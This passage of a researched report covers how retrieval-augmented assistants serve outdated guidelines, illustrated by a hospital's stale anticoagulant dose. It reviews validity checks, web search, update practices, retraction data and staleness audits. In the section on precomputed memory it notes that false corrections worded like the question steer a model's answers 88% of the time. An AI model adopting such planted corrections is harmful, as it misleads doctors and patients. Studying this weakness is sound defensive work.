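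The links help only if the corpus contains the new version. When the researchers removed about three quarters of the versions from the software corpus, the share of questions about undocumented changes for which the system named the right version fell from 82% to 20%. It could usually still tell which two remaining versions the change fell between. The researchers removed versions from the middle of the sequence, whereas the hospital's corpus lacks the latest one, so even a perfect graph of that corpus would show the 2022 guideline as current.

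Xu's SmartVector stores validity dates and replacement links with each passage. It ranks passages by a weighted sum of similarity (35%), timeliness (25%), confidence in the source (25%) and links to other passages (15%). On 138 synthetic questions, this raised accuracy from 31% to 62% and cut outdated answers to questions about current policy from 35% to 13%. Using only similarity and timeliness worked better, with 67% accuracy and 7% outdated answers. Xu suggests that the confidence score favoured authoritative but older documents.

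SmartVector's default settings would be a poor choice for medicine. A passage outside its validity interval gets a timeliness score of 0.05, while a valid passage starts at 1 and its score halves every 30 days. After about 130 days, a valid guideline therefore scores lower for timeliness than an expired one. A hospital that adopted the design should drop this decay and keep the validity dates. Xu presents SmartVector as a framework with a first implementation, and the synthetic test is too simple to show how well it would work on real guidelines.

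### The model's own knowledge as an alarm

If a model learned the 5 mg dose in training and the guideline gives 10 mg, the system could detect the conflict by running the question once without documents and once with them, then comparing the answers. This would have flagged all 74 cases in which an outdated statement changed GPT-5.5's medical answer from correct to incorrect, because the model had answered each question correctly without the statement.

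*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which the model gives its own answer and the document's answer separately, then identifies the point on which they conflict. When the researchers swapped names in the documents, this method was right 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a prompt that warned the model about conflicts. Swapped names are artificial errors, and an outdated dose may be harder for a model to reject because it was once correct.

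The alarm depends on the model knowing the new recommendation. Guan and colleagues published a test called TempoMed-Bench in May 2026, with 721 questions based on guideline revisions. They drew it from 3,411 sequences of guidelines in which the same organisation had revised its advice on the same topic. Accuracy declined steadily for newer guidelines, so the alarm would be weakest for recent changes, which are also the most likely to be missing from a hospital's corpus.

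Models are even worse at identifying when advice changed. For guidelines with two versions, Guan and colleagues asked models whether each recommendation applied, separately for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers changed at the right point in under 4% of cases and fluctuated irregularly in 78%. A model might therefore correctly give the current dose as 5 mg but miss that it was 10 mg until March 2026. If the lawyer asks about January, the model could wrongly flag the 10 mg document as out of date.

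When the model and the document disagree, either could be out of date. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that the amount of disagreement was the same whether or not the model was right. The paper also tested AdaCAD, which pushes an answer harder towards the document the more the model and the document disagree. On questions the model could answer correctly without a document, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong documents, compared with 20% for a model that simply read them.

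The meaning of a disagreement depends on how reliable each side is to begin with. Let *s* be the probability that the document is outdated and *m* the probability that the model's own answer is. If these are independent, and the two disagree only when exactly one of them is outdated, then

$$P(\text{document outdated} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{s(1-m)}{s(1-m) + (1-s)m}.$$

Suppose the model is out of date on 5% of questions. If a hospital renews its guidelines every three years, about 9% of them are out of date, and they are the cause of 65% of disagreements between the model and the guidelines. If it renews them every year, about 3% are out of date and that share falls to 37%, so most disagreements occur because the model is out of date.

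A disagreement between the model and a document doesn't always mean that one of them is out of date, because models also make ordinary mistakes. A recent change can also leave both out of date, in which case they agree and the problem goes unnoticed. Comparing dates offers some help. If the document is newer than the model's training cutoff, a disagreement is what one would expect from an out-of-date model. If the document is several years older than the cutoff, the disagreement deserves a closer look. In either case, the disagreement is a better reason to check with the publisher than to decide that the model or the document is right.

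A model can find the newer document and still not understand its effect on the old one. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions in which the later one expressly overruled the earlier. The models received the full later opinion, with a median length of about 17,600 words, and had to identify the case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 73%, followed by GPT-5 at 71%.

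The researchers then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 correctly answered yes for 75% of the 236 pairs and wrongly answered no for 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes for only 42%, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. Both models were right every time when asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but that question can be answered from the dates alone, since a 1987 decision can't overrule one from 1991.

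These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The test also made the task easier by giving every model the overruling opinion. An assistant that retrieves only the old case has to rely on memory to recognize that it was overruled, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Live web search

A search of the medical society's website in September 2026 would have found the new nelaxaban guideline. Web search can supply both the missing document and evidence that the old one no longer applies. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs, including drug labels, company figures and footballers' clubs. Search raised the models' accuracy in judging claims about these facts by 27 to 42 points.

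Results in medicine are mixed. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked models 142 questions about current Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds for which age groups. Ten models scored 52% to 82% from memory and 84% to 95% with web search. Guan and colleagues found much less benefit from two research agents that search the medical literature. The agents changed accuracy by −3 to +6 points on questions about current guidelines, and a gain of 14 points appeared only on questions about past guidelines. In Google's study, search results helped the models somewhat, but less than the revised edition did.

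The difference may come from where the rules appear. Official Australian schedules are fairly easy to find, while a guideline in a journal is mixed in with years of papers that repeat the one it replaced. Guan and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 found the right guideline but still answered wrongly, apparently because a general web search had added documents that conflicted with it.

Search therefore reintroduces old documents. Walters and colleagues give an example from August 2026, when a model was asked to judge the claim that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search of PayPal's site, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. It cited an outdated article on the company's site, so a grounding check against that article would presumably have passed the answer.

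Models often answer from snippets, the short extracts in a list of search results. Across seven model setups, 6.4% of these answers were outdated, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Part of this gap may arise because models open pages more often for some kinds of question than others. But putting the right page in the prompt cut one model's outdated answers on 50 sports claims from 14 to none.

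In the questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer. A grounding check that read the whole page instead of the snippet should catch most of those errors.

Cleaning up search results after retrieval has helped little so far. Hu and colleagues tried reranking the pages, filtering them and structuring the evidence. When some of the pages were outdated, GPT-5.4-mini scored 62.5% with each method and 64.6% with none of them. Filtering did help in one of their harder tests, which used deliberately misleading pages, raising accuracy from 43% to 58%.

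An open search also takes away the hospital's control over which sources the system uses, which was its reason for choosing its own corpus. The search can return American advice to a British doctor, or another hospital's old protocol. The system could avoid much of this by searching only the website of the body that issued the guideline, and only to check whether a newer version exists.

### Showing the date or declining to answer

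An assistant could also leave the judgement to the doctor by displaying "2022 guideline" beside the dose. Huwiler and colleagues recommend showing the source and version of every passage. They did not test whether readers notice or act on this information, and the other experiments described here measured models' answers, not doctors' decisions. A year alone is probably a weak warning, because many guidelines of that age still apply. A label such as "Last confirmed with the publisher in January 2026" would give the doctor a better reason to check.

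Declining to answer is safer when the only document is out of date. Ouyang and colleagues found that outdated passages did more harm than having no relevant passage, which supports withholding them. But models seldom decline on their own. In Epstein's test without search, the best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, gave a confident wrong answer to 6.6% of the questions and declined to answer only 0.7%. On five immunisation questions for which the guideline deliberately gives no instruction, 82% of answers across all the models gave an instruction anyway.

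Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20% of the questions but still gave confident wrong answers to 25%. As Epstein argues, a product can pass declined questions to a person, but not undetected errors. Someone then has to answer the declined questions, and if there are too many, doctors may stop using the assistant.

Software could instead decide when to decline to answer. *Chronofy* (2026) proposes giving each document a validity score that decays exponentially with age. The system's confidence can't exceed the lowest score among the documents it used, and if that confidence falls below a chosen threshold, the system requests newer data instead of answering.

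This has the same flaw as ranking by age. At the rate in the Spanish guidelines, a threshold of 80% would block every recommendation more than about three and a half years old, although nearly four in five of those just over the limit would still be valid. The lowest score also overstates the reliability of an answer that needs several documents. If three independent recommendations each have a 78% chance of being valid, the chance that all three are is only 47%. An age limit is a reasonable way to decide when to check a document, but the check is still necessary.

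### A check in two parts

A better check would test support and validity separately and log both results. The support test would be an ordinary grounding check. The validity test would look up the passage in a record and check whether it applied on the date the question concerns. Ordinary software can compare the dates, so this part wouldn't depend on a model's judgement.

Suppose the record gives passage *d* a start date *a*, an end date *b* if anyone has replaced it, and the date *k* when someone last confirmed its status with the publisher. For a question about date *t*, the result would be

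$$V(d,t) = \begin{cases} \text{not valid} & \text{if } t < a \text{ or } t \ge b \\ \text{valid} & \text{if } a \le t < b \text{ and } t - k \le L \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where *L* is the longest acceptable time since the last confirmation. If there is no end date, *b* counts as infinite. An answer would pass only if every claim had support from at least one passage with the result "valid".

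Without the "unknown" result, the hospital's record would show the 2022 guideline as valid simply because nobody had entered an end date. To keep the chance of an unnoticed replacement below 1%, the operator must set *L* to at most −ln(0.99)/*h*, where *h* is the hazard. That is about 58 days at the Spanish rate and about a week at the rate of NICE's COVID-19 recommendations. The Spanish figure measures new evidence, not revisions by the publisher, so it gives only a rough starting point.

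The test would need the following data for each recommendation, and someone would have to keep them current.

| Field | Entry for the 10 mg recommendation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing body and country | The medical society and its country | Keeps out advice from elsewhere |
| Start of validity | June 1, 2022 | Excludes rules that don't apply yet |
| End of validity | March 10, 2026 | Excludes rules that no longer apply |
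| Replacement | The 5 mg recommendation of 2026 | Leads to the right passage |
| Type of change | Revision by the society | Distinguishes a decision from a reprint |
| Last confirmation | January 2026 | Shows when the status needs another check |
| Last evidence search | The date of the panel's last search for studies | Shows how old the evidence is |

In September 2026, the hospital's record would not yet contain the end date or the replacement. The 10 mg answer would pass the support test, but the validity test would return "unknown" because the last confirmation was eight months old. The system would then look for a newer version on the society's website, enter March 10 as the end date and retrieve the 2026 passage. The new answer, 5 mg, would pass both tests. If the website were unavailable, the assistant could decline to answer or show the old dose with a clear warning.

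The system should normally give the model only the valid passage. In one of Yadav's tests, a small model answered 95% of questions correctly when given only the current value, and 85% when also given the old one, even though labels marked which was current. Large models handle such labels better, but a doctor who wants the current dose doesn't need the old one.

Checking whether a document still applies requires looking for a replacement as well as rereading the same page. For each question in the Australian test, Epstein stores the source's address, a supporting quotation and the date the rule took effect, and software regularly checks that the quotation is still there. One reference answer, on acute rheumatic fever, was still out of date until a correction in October 2026. If an old guideline stays online unchanged after its successor appears at another address, the quotation will still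 match.

Even with a complete record, a system would have passed the 10 mg answer in the summer of 2025, during the source delay. But the last field in the table could at least have shown the doctor that the panel's evidence search predated the bleeding study.

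## Ways of keeping guidelines and corpora current

Publishers can shorten the source delay, which lasted 26 months for nelaxaban, by noticing new evidence sooner and revising faster. Operators can shorten the copy delay by checking for publishers' updates more often and removing old text from every part of their systems.

### Reviews at fixed intervals

Many publishers review guidelines on a fixed schedule, usually every three years. That interval comes from Shekelle and colleagues' cautious estimate of when one guideline in ten will be outdated. The *Concise Guidelines of the European Cardiac Arrhythmias Society (ECAS)*, on a procedure for irregular heartbeat, allow up to five years before work on an update starts, or less if important evidence appears. NICE used to keep a "static list" of guidelines for which it expected no new evidence for several years, and reviewed those every five years.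 NICE's *Principles of the interim surveillance process and methods* describes a quick check two, six and ten years after publication and a more thorough one after four and eight.

If a change is equally likely at any time, it waits on average half the interval between reviews before a review begins, or 18 months when the interval is three years. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) puts the traditional development cycle at 18 to 24 months. If the review led to a full new guideline, the change would therefore take three to three and a half years on average to reach readers.

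Thorough reviews also take a lot of work. The Spanish team's check took about 47 hours for each outdated recommendation it found, not counting the time to rewrite it. On a fixed schedule, much of that work goes into topics where nothing has changed.

### Cheaper searches

A publisher can save time by searching less of the literature when checking whether a guideline needs updating. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues on six topics from a 1996 US guide to preventive care. One team searched the literature in full, while another looked mainly at review articles, commentaries and editorials. The limited search found fewer studies, but experts considered none of the missed ones important to the decision whether to update. Six topics are too few to show that limited searches are safe in general.

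The same review reports that Johnston and colleagues searched thoroughly for new evidence relevant to 20 cancer guidelines over a year and found 80 pieces. Of these, 19 contributed to changes in six of the guidelines, and the other 61 supported the existing advice. The researchers concluded that they could have searched fewer sources, but they still found the work demanding.

The Spanish team's protocol, *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, describes one way to build a narrow search, using only the few terms needed to retrieve every study behind the original recommendation. This should work well for finding new trials of old treatments, but it could easily miss a drug that was unknown when the panel wrote its guideline.

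In *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025) present a system that extracts details of the patients, treatments and results from reports of randomised trials, then filters the trials for a given guideline. For a German guideline on oesophageal cancer, it found 15 later-phase trials that the guideline team had never screened. Experts judged nine of them potentially relevant. The team had missed six of those nine because the drug was not in its search terms.

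Borchert and colleagues then tested the filters on the trials that experts had considered relevant during two guideline updates. Precision is the share of retrieved trials that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant trials that the system retrieved. Each row also applies the filters from the rows above it.

| Filter | Oesophageal cancer: precision, recall | Hodgkin lymphoma: precision, recall |
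|---|---|---|
| All randomised trials on the disease | 18%, 89% | 73%, 100% |
| Phase III (large, late-stage) or later | 36%, 57% | 86%, 60% |
| No trials in children, and a statistically significant result | 41%, 43% | 100%, 25% |

The strictest of these filters would have left someone watching the oesophageal guideline with 37 papers to read, instead of the 3,008 references that the team screened. But those 37 included only 15 of the 35 relevant trials. The filter is therefore useful as an alarm between full reviews, but it can't replace them. A trial counted as relevant if it belonged in the update, whether or not it changed the advice, so the test doesn't show how many practice-changing trials the filter would catch.

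Guidelines could certainly be updated faster. Borchert and colleagues examined 22 treatments that German cancer guidelines first recommended between 2022 and 2024. Recommendations based on phase III trials came an average of 1.7 years after the results were published. For those based on earlier-phase trials, the average was three years, and in one case the delay was almost twelve. Some of this is due to bad timing. Just after the oesophageal cancer guideline team finished its search, journals published two more phase III reports on one of the drugs it was considering.

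Language models may eventually do more of this updating. Altammami and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of automation in guideline development. Only six dealt with finding evidence, and none connected the separate steps into a tested system at a working guideline programme. The review found almost no evidence on safety or cost. Automatic detection is promising, but researchers have tested it mostly on past updates.

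### Updates triggered by events

A publisher can also wait for an event to prompt a check. NICE now works mainly this way, according to the guide that replaced its old chapter on checking guidelines (NICE, 2025). At a minimum, staff consider information that people send in and safety alerts from the UK medicines regulator. When they publish a guideline, they also decide whether to track particular events, such as the publication of trial results or the launch of a cheaper generic drug. If a recommendation rests on uncertain evidence and a relevant study is under way, they can schedule a review for when the results are expected.

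This works well for changes that someone expects. If the medical society had listed the bleeding study as an event to track when it published the 2022 guideline, it could have started work within days of the results in January 2024.

NICE's approach can miss evidence that nobody expected or reported. NICE no longer promises to check every guideline after a set number of years, so an old guideline with no recent review may not have been examined for some time. It carries out reactive reviews only as capacity allows. According to the earlier version of the chapter, which describes its methods in May 2025, NICE had more than 350 published guidelines and dealt with safety issues first. That order is sensible, but a change that isn't urgent could wait a long time. The new guide gives no figures on how soon NICE catches a change or how many it misses.

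NHMRC's *Updating* (2024), advice from Australia's national health research council, recommends that guideline groups decide in advance when to review individual recommendations and what threshold to set for changing them, even if they can't yet fund the update. The advice is good, though untested. A threshold would have spared the society an argument in 2024 about whether one bleeding study was enough to justify a change.

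In 2006, *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reported no known World Health Organization (WHO) policy for withdrawing out-of-date guidelines. It advised WHO to monitor its guidelines routinely and to consider permanent panels with rotating members. WHO's handbook for guideline development is now in its second edition, and WHO continues to add chapters that it publishes separately, so an operator who copied only the main handbook would miss them.

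### Living guidelines

In a living guideline, a panel watches the evidence continuously and revises individual recommendations as soon as they need it. NICE ran its COVID-19 guidelines this way. Staff searched the literature every week, checked relevant ongoing trials every month, and could call on a standing group of experts when they found relevant new evidence.

McFarlane and colleagues followed all 1,182 recommendations in these 26 guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022, counting each revised version as a new recommendation. NICE published an update or withdrawal an average of 29 days after the evidence or information that prompted it, or 23 days for drugs. The German cancer guidelines took 1.7 years to adopt the results of a phase III trial, although that delay was measured from the trial's publication, not from when someone noticed it.

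The overall median lifespan of 739 days hides large differences between kinds of advice.

| Kind of recommendation | Number | A quarter had ended after | Half had ended after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatments | 205 | 161 days | 335 days |
| Other treatments | 80 | 354 days | 775 days |
| Diagnosis | 146 | 328 days | 368 days |
| Patients' experience of care | 110 | 345 days | 733 days |
| Organisation of services | 620 | 643 days | 739 days |

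More than half of the recommendations concerned the organisation of services, such as how to run a clinic during the pandemic. Most of these lasted well over a year and a half, and then many ended within a few months of each other. NICE probably withdrew or merged whole guidelines then, since McFarlane and colleagues note that withdrawals, which they counted as major updates, were common in this group. The 739 days therefore partly reflect when NICE reorganised its guidelines, and the figures for drugs are better evidence of how fast medical knowledge was changing.

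Publishers can use these differences to decide which topics to check most often. A weekly search for new drug trials was worthwhile because a quarter of the drug recommendations lasted less than six months. For advice on organising clinics, a search every few months would probably have caught nearly as much as a weekly one. Searching every week for each of NICE's 350 guidelines would mean more than 18,000 searches a year, so publishers have to be selective.

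The strength of the evidence is a poor basis for that selection. In US cardiology, recommendations based on expert opinion were less likely to survive into the next edition than those backed by several trials. The pattern was reversed for COVID-19, where recommendations based on quantitative evidence had a median lifespan of 321 days, compared with 739 days for those based on the committee's consensus. New trials kept appearing for treatments that had already been tested in trials, but nobody was running trials of clinic layouts. The amount of research under way is probably what matters.

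McFarlane and colleagues don't report what the programme cost, and they didn't compare it with COVID-19 guidelines updated on an ordinary schedule. NICE also had unusual advantages, including being able to reuse other organisations' data. A society with one part-time methodologist could not revise all its advice in 29 days, but it might manage this for the few recommendations where a mistake could kill someone.

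### Copying the publisher's changes

Operators need to know when a guideline has been revised, but they usually can't rely on the publisher to tell them. Ghazal, Khabsa and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations update practice guidelines and found that only 12% specified a way of highlighting what had changed, and only 5% specified a way of notifying users.

Copying the source on a schedule is safer. NICE (2018) describes a service that lets software download NICE guidance directly. Operators keep a local copy, which they must normally refresh at least every seven days, or every 24 hours for some uses, and immediately if NICE asks. To avoid downloading everything each time, the software can send the date or version code of its copy. The server replies with code 304 if nothing has changed, or 410 if the document is gone.

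Using the Spanish rate as a rough guide, the stale-share formula gives an average of about 0.06% of documents awaiting replacement under a weekly refresh. Copying every night instead would help very little more in most fields. Nearly all the remaining staleness would come from the publisher's delay.

The schedule works only if the software also removes documents. NICE offers a version of each feed that leaves out withdrawn guidance. If a hospital's software adds and replaces documents from that feed but never deletes any, withdrawn guidelines stay in the corpus. Outdated versions can also remain when NICE substantially updates a guideline from before 2015, because it republishes the guideline with a new number. Software that looks up each document by its old number could then keep the old version beside the new one. After every refresh, the software should compare its full list of documents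 with the publisher's and delete any that the publisher no longer lists.

Access to NICE's content service is free for use within the UK, while operators elsewhere pay £40,000 a year. According to NICE's application form, anyone who wants to use AI on its content must get a licence through this service, which gives NICE some control over old copies. A draft NICE licence dated August 2017 requires operators to refresh their content and to report each month when new content was installed. When the licence ends, the operator must take reasonable steps to tell users how current the information is. These duties are contractual, so they bind only those who sign. A hospital that downloads guidelines by hand from a society with no such service gets no reminder to update them.

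### Retracted papers and overruled cases

Operators can check for retracted research papers in one database instead of on every journal's website. Crossref's *Retraction Watch* describes this free database, which the staff of Retraction Watch update every working day. Crossref, a non-profit organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly papers, acquired the database in 2023. Every night, software can look up each paper's identifier and remove or mark any paper in the corpus that is listed as retracted. In the hospital's case, this should have caught the migraine paper within days of its retraction in May 2026.

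Operators should check more than one source of retraction data, because a retraction may be missing from one of them. Crossref's records combine the Retraction Watch data with publishers' own notices, and Crossref notes that the same retraction may appear more than once. *Retracted articles* (2026), a post on the forum of the reference manager Zotero, describes a paper that the publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref's records on December 1, 2025. About four months later Zotero still didn't flag it, and the user suspected that the program checked only the Retraction Watch list. This is a single user's report, but checking both sources takes little effort.

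Even then, a lookup can miss problems in two ways. Crossref warns that its data on corrections and expressions of concern are less complete than those on retractions, so a lookup could miss a correction to a dose. A lookup also checks only the paper itself. If a review in the corpus pooled the invented migraine results with genuine ones, looking up the review's own identifier would not reveal the problem. The software would have to look up every paper in the review's reference list to find such cases, and a person would then have to judge whether the review's conclusion still holds.

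Lawyers have had a similar tool for much longer. A citator, such as LexisNexis's Shepard's, records how later decisions have treated a case and shows a warning if a court has overruled it. An operator with access to a citator can use it to mark each case in the corpus with its status. But marking only the whole case is too coarse for *Chevron*, which is only partly overruled, or for the later abortion case that Lexis+ AI cited, which was itself still good law. Someone also has to link the warning to each passage that repeats the old rule.

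### Expiry dates, owners and archives

A simpler rule is to stop serving a document after a fixed period unless someone renews it. In the study by Ghazal and colleagues, 12% of organisations expired their guidelines on a set schedule, and an operator can do the same with its own copies.

The nelaxaban guideline shows how hard it is to choose the period. With a limit of three years from publication, the 2022 guideline would have left the corpus in June 2025, nine months before its replacement. The society still recommended 10 mg then, and doctors would have lost the rest of the guideline's advice too. With a five-year limit, it would have stayed until June 2027, 15 months after the society changed the dose. An expiry date works better as a deadline for checking with the publisher than as a date for automatic removal. The assistant must also decline to answer once a document has expired, since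 otherwise the model will answer from memory.

*GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*, a checklist for guideline groups, includes an item on deciding who will monitor the literature and whether AI tools will help. The team that tried the checklist on a set of allergy guidelines had not reached the updating stage, so this item is untested. A hospital could apply the same idea by making a named person responsible for confirming each document's status.

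Suppose a hospital has 300 guidelines and wants to check each one every 58 days, the interval that keeps the chance of an unnoticed replacement below 1% at the Spanish rate. At five minutes per check, this takes about 160 hours a year, or a month of full-time work for one person. Software can do most of the checking for publishers with a feed like NICE's, which leaves the owners more time to check guidelines from other publishers.

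When a new version arrives, it is usually better to move the old one from the main search index to an archive than to delete it. Deletion is the surest way to keep the old version out of answers, but an investigator or a lawyer may still need it. The archive stores each old version with its validity interval, and the system searches it only for questions about the past. The nearly perfect scores in French tax law came from a collection of this kind. The archive depends on correct end dates, and the German and French researchers had the advantage of working with statutes, whose dates are public record.

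### Copies that survive an update

Replacing a file doesn't necessarily remove its content from the system. Suppose the pharmacy had replaced the nelaxaban guideline on March 17, 2026. The search index would still have contained the old passages until someone ran the software that splits and embeds documents. If the assistant also used stored answers to common questions, or a summary of all the hospital's advice on blood thinners that a language model had written in February, those would still have contained the old 10 mg dose. A grounding check that compared a new answer with the February summary would have passed the old dose, even though the guideline was up to date.

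One precaution is to record which version of which document each passage, summary and stored answer came from. When a document changes, software can delete or rebuild everything that came from it. This is common practice in other kinds of software, but its effect on the answers of RAG systems is untested.

Precomputed memory is a newer layer of this kind, and the hardest to correct. When a language model reads a text, it calculates a set of numbers for each token. If users keep asking about the same documents, an operator can save and reuse these numbers so that the model doesn't have to reread the documents for each question. Another method trains a smaller set of numbers to imitate the full one. Nobody can edit a single fact in such a memory, because the numbers for each token depend on all the text before it. If a dose changes on page 3, everything stored for the later pages is also slightly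 wrong.

Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested whether an operator could keep the old memory and supply a correction with it. The experiment used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and invented texts of about 6,000 tokens, each with one outdated fact. Each question required combining two facts, and Shepard kept only those that the model answered correctly from the corrected text and incorrectly from the outdated one.

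With a single correction beside the old text, the model answered only about a third of these questions correctly. When the correction was one of 512 updates, the rest about other facts, the share fell to 9%. Retrieving only the most relevant updates raised it to 24%. The model did better on questions about a single fact, answering about 80% correctly with 32 updates.

These results matter even to operators who don't use precomputed memory, because the model did just as badly when it read the old text afresh with the single correction beside it. A hospital would create the same setup if it kept the 2022 guideline and added a one-line notice about the new dose, so replacing the text is much safer than annotating it.

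The wording of a correction made a large difference. When the correction repeated the question it was meant to answer, the model used it in 93% of cases. But the model also adopted a false value in 88% of cases when a false correction was worded the same way, so anyone who can add corrections to such a system can largely control its answers. Shepard tested this wording with only one correction at a time, so it may work less well when there are many.

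Rebuilding the memory works, but not when it is done in the way that takes the least effort. In another experiment, Shepard added patient records to a trained memory one at a time, over 13 rounds.

| Method | Accuracy after 13 rounds | Cost of the last update, compared with starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 35.0% | None |
| Trained on the new record only | 37.5% | About 1/15 |
| New record plus half of the earlier training material | 51.8% | About 1/2 |
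| New record plus all of the earlier material | 52.5% | About 6% more |
| Trained afresh on everything | 46.4% | The same |

Training on the new record alone made the model forget the earlier ones, so thirteen updates gave almost no benefit. The differences between the three best methods are too small to be reliable, and all three did much worse than having the model read the full records. Newer models probably handle corrections better, but until someone shows this, an operator should rebuild such a memory whenever an important fact in it changes.

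### An audit for stale answers

After doing all this, an operator still needs to check that it works. The hospital's original test set can't be used for this because its reference answers came from the same corpus. A better audit uses questions about things that have just changed, with reference answers from outside the corpus.

Each month, someone would collect recent changes from the publishers the hospital follows and, for each change, write a question whose answer it changed. The Google team built its patient cases in much the same way. The reference answer must come from the publisher's current version, not the hospital's copy. The assistant would then answer the questions, and the auditor would record whether each answer is current, outdated, otherwise wrong or missing, along with the passage it cites. As questions age, new ones would replace them.

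When checking whether a corpus is current, the retrieved passage matters as much as the answer. A model that learned the current 5 mg dose in training might give it even if the retrieved guideline is outdated, making the corpus look current when it isn't. The assistant might also retrieve the new guideline and misread it, which calls for a different repair than updating the corpus.

Such an audit can also measure the copy delay. Let *R(a)* be the share of changes made *a* months ago for which the corpus still supplies the old text. If the delay is stable over time, its average is

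$$\text{average copy delay} = \int_0^\infty R(a)\,da.$$

Suppose the old text still appears for 80% of the changes from the past month, 50% of those from the month before, 20% of those from the month before that, and none of the older ones. The average delay is about 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.5 months. If some changes never reach the corpus, the average is meaningless, and the operator should look for the documents that nobody is updating.

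Thirty questions are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rule one out. If the corpus supplied the current text for all 30 changes, the true share of missed changes could still be as high as 10%. The auditor should also include some questions about advice that hasn't changed, to check that an update hasn't damaged anything else.

Using a model as the judge makes large audits of documents feasible. In *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) looked for answers to 1,115 patient questions in 102 handbooks from 23 US transplant centres, then compared the answers in pairs. In 91% of the 1.77 million pairs, at least one handbook had no answer. About a fifth of the remaining pairs differed in substance, but only 87 pairs contained a direct contradiction. In a sample of pairs where two people agreed on the right label,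 the model chose the same label 88% of the time.

Li and colleagues looked for disagreement between handbooks, which doesn't reliably show that one is out of date. Two centres' handbooks can differ because their patients do, and two that are equally out of date can agree. A hospital could use their method to find conflicting passages in its own corpus, but it would still need the publishers' current versions to tell which is right. To check for source delay as well, clinicians could compare the hospital's guidelines with the few large trials that a filter like Borchert's picks out each month. No one has yet tested a staleness audit that combines these steps.

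### The practices compared

| Practice | Delay it addresses | What it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review at fixed intervals | Source | Changes soon after a review | Survival studies give a rough basis for three years |
| Limited search or automatic filter | Source | New drugs, or trials that the filter excludes | Small tests on past updates, such as that by Borchert and colleagues |
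| Updates triggered by events | Source | Evidence that nobody expected or reported | NICE uses it but gives no figures on missed changes |
| Living guideline | Source | Topics that the publisher can't afford to watch | 29 days from trigger to update in McFarlane and colleagues, with no comparison group |
| Scheduled copying | Copy | Withdrawn or renumbered documents, if software never deletes | Follows from the arithmetic of renewal |
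| Change notices | Copy | Changes that the publisher doesn't announce | Few publishers specify how they notify users |
| Retraction data | Copy | Corrections, and reviews that used a retracted paper | Good data, but untested effect on answers |
| Citator | Copy | Old rules repeated in cases that are still good law | Errors in a commercial tool show the limits |
| Expiry date | Copy, and source by chance | Changes before the date | Untested |
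| Named owner | Copy | Whatever the owner overlooks | Recommended, but untested |
| Archive with validity intervals | Copy | Changes with no recorded end date | Strong results in tests on statutes |
| Rebuilding everything derived from a document | Copy | Text with no record of its source | Shepard's tests of one kind of memory, mainly on one small model |
| Staleness audit | Measures copy delay | Changes that no publisher has made yet | Untested as a whole |

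The new nelaxaban dose would have reached doctors about six weeks after the bleeding study if the medical society had searched for new studies every week and revised its advice as fast as NICE did during the pandemic, and if the hospital had copied the society's website every week. Few societies could work that fast, but the hospital could have made weekly copies on its own at little cost.
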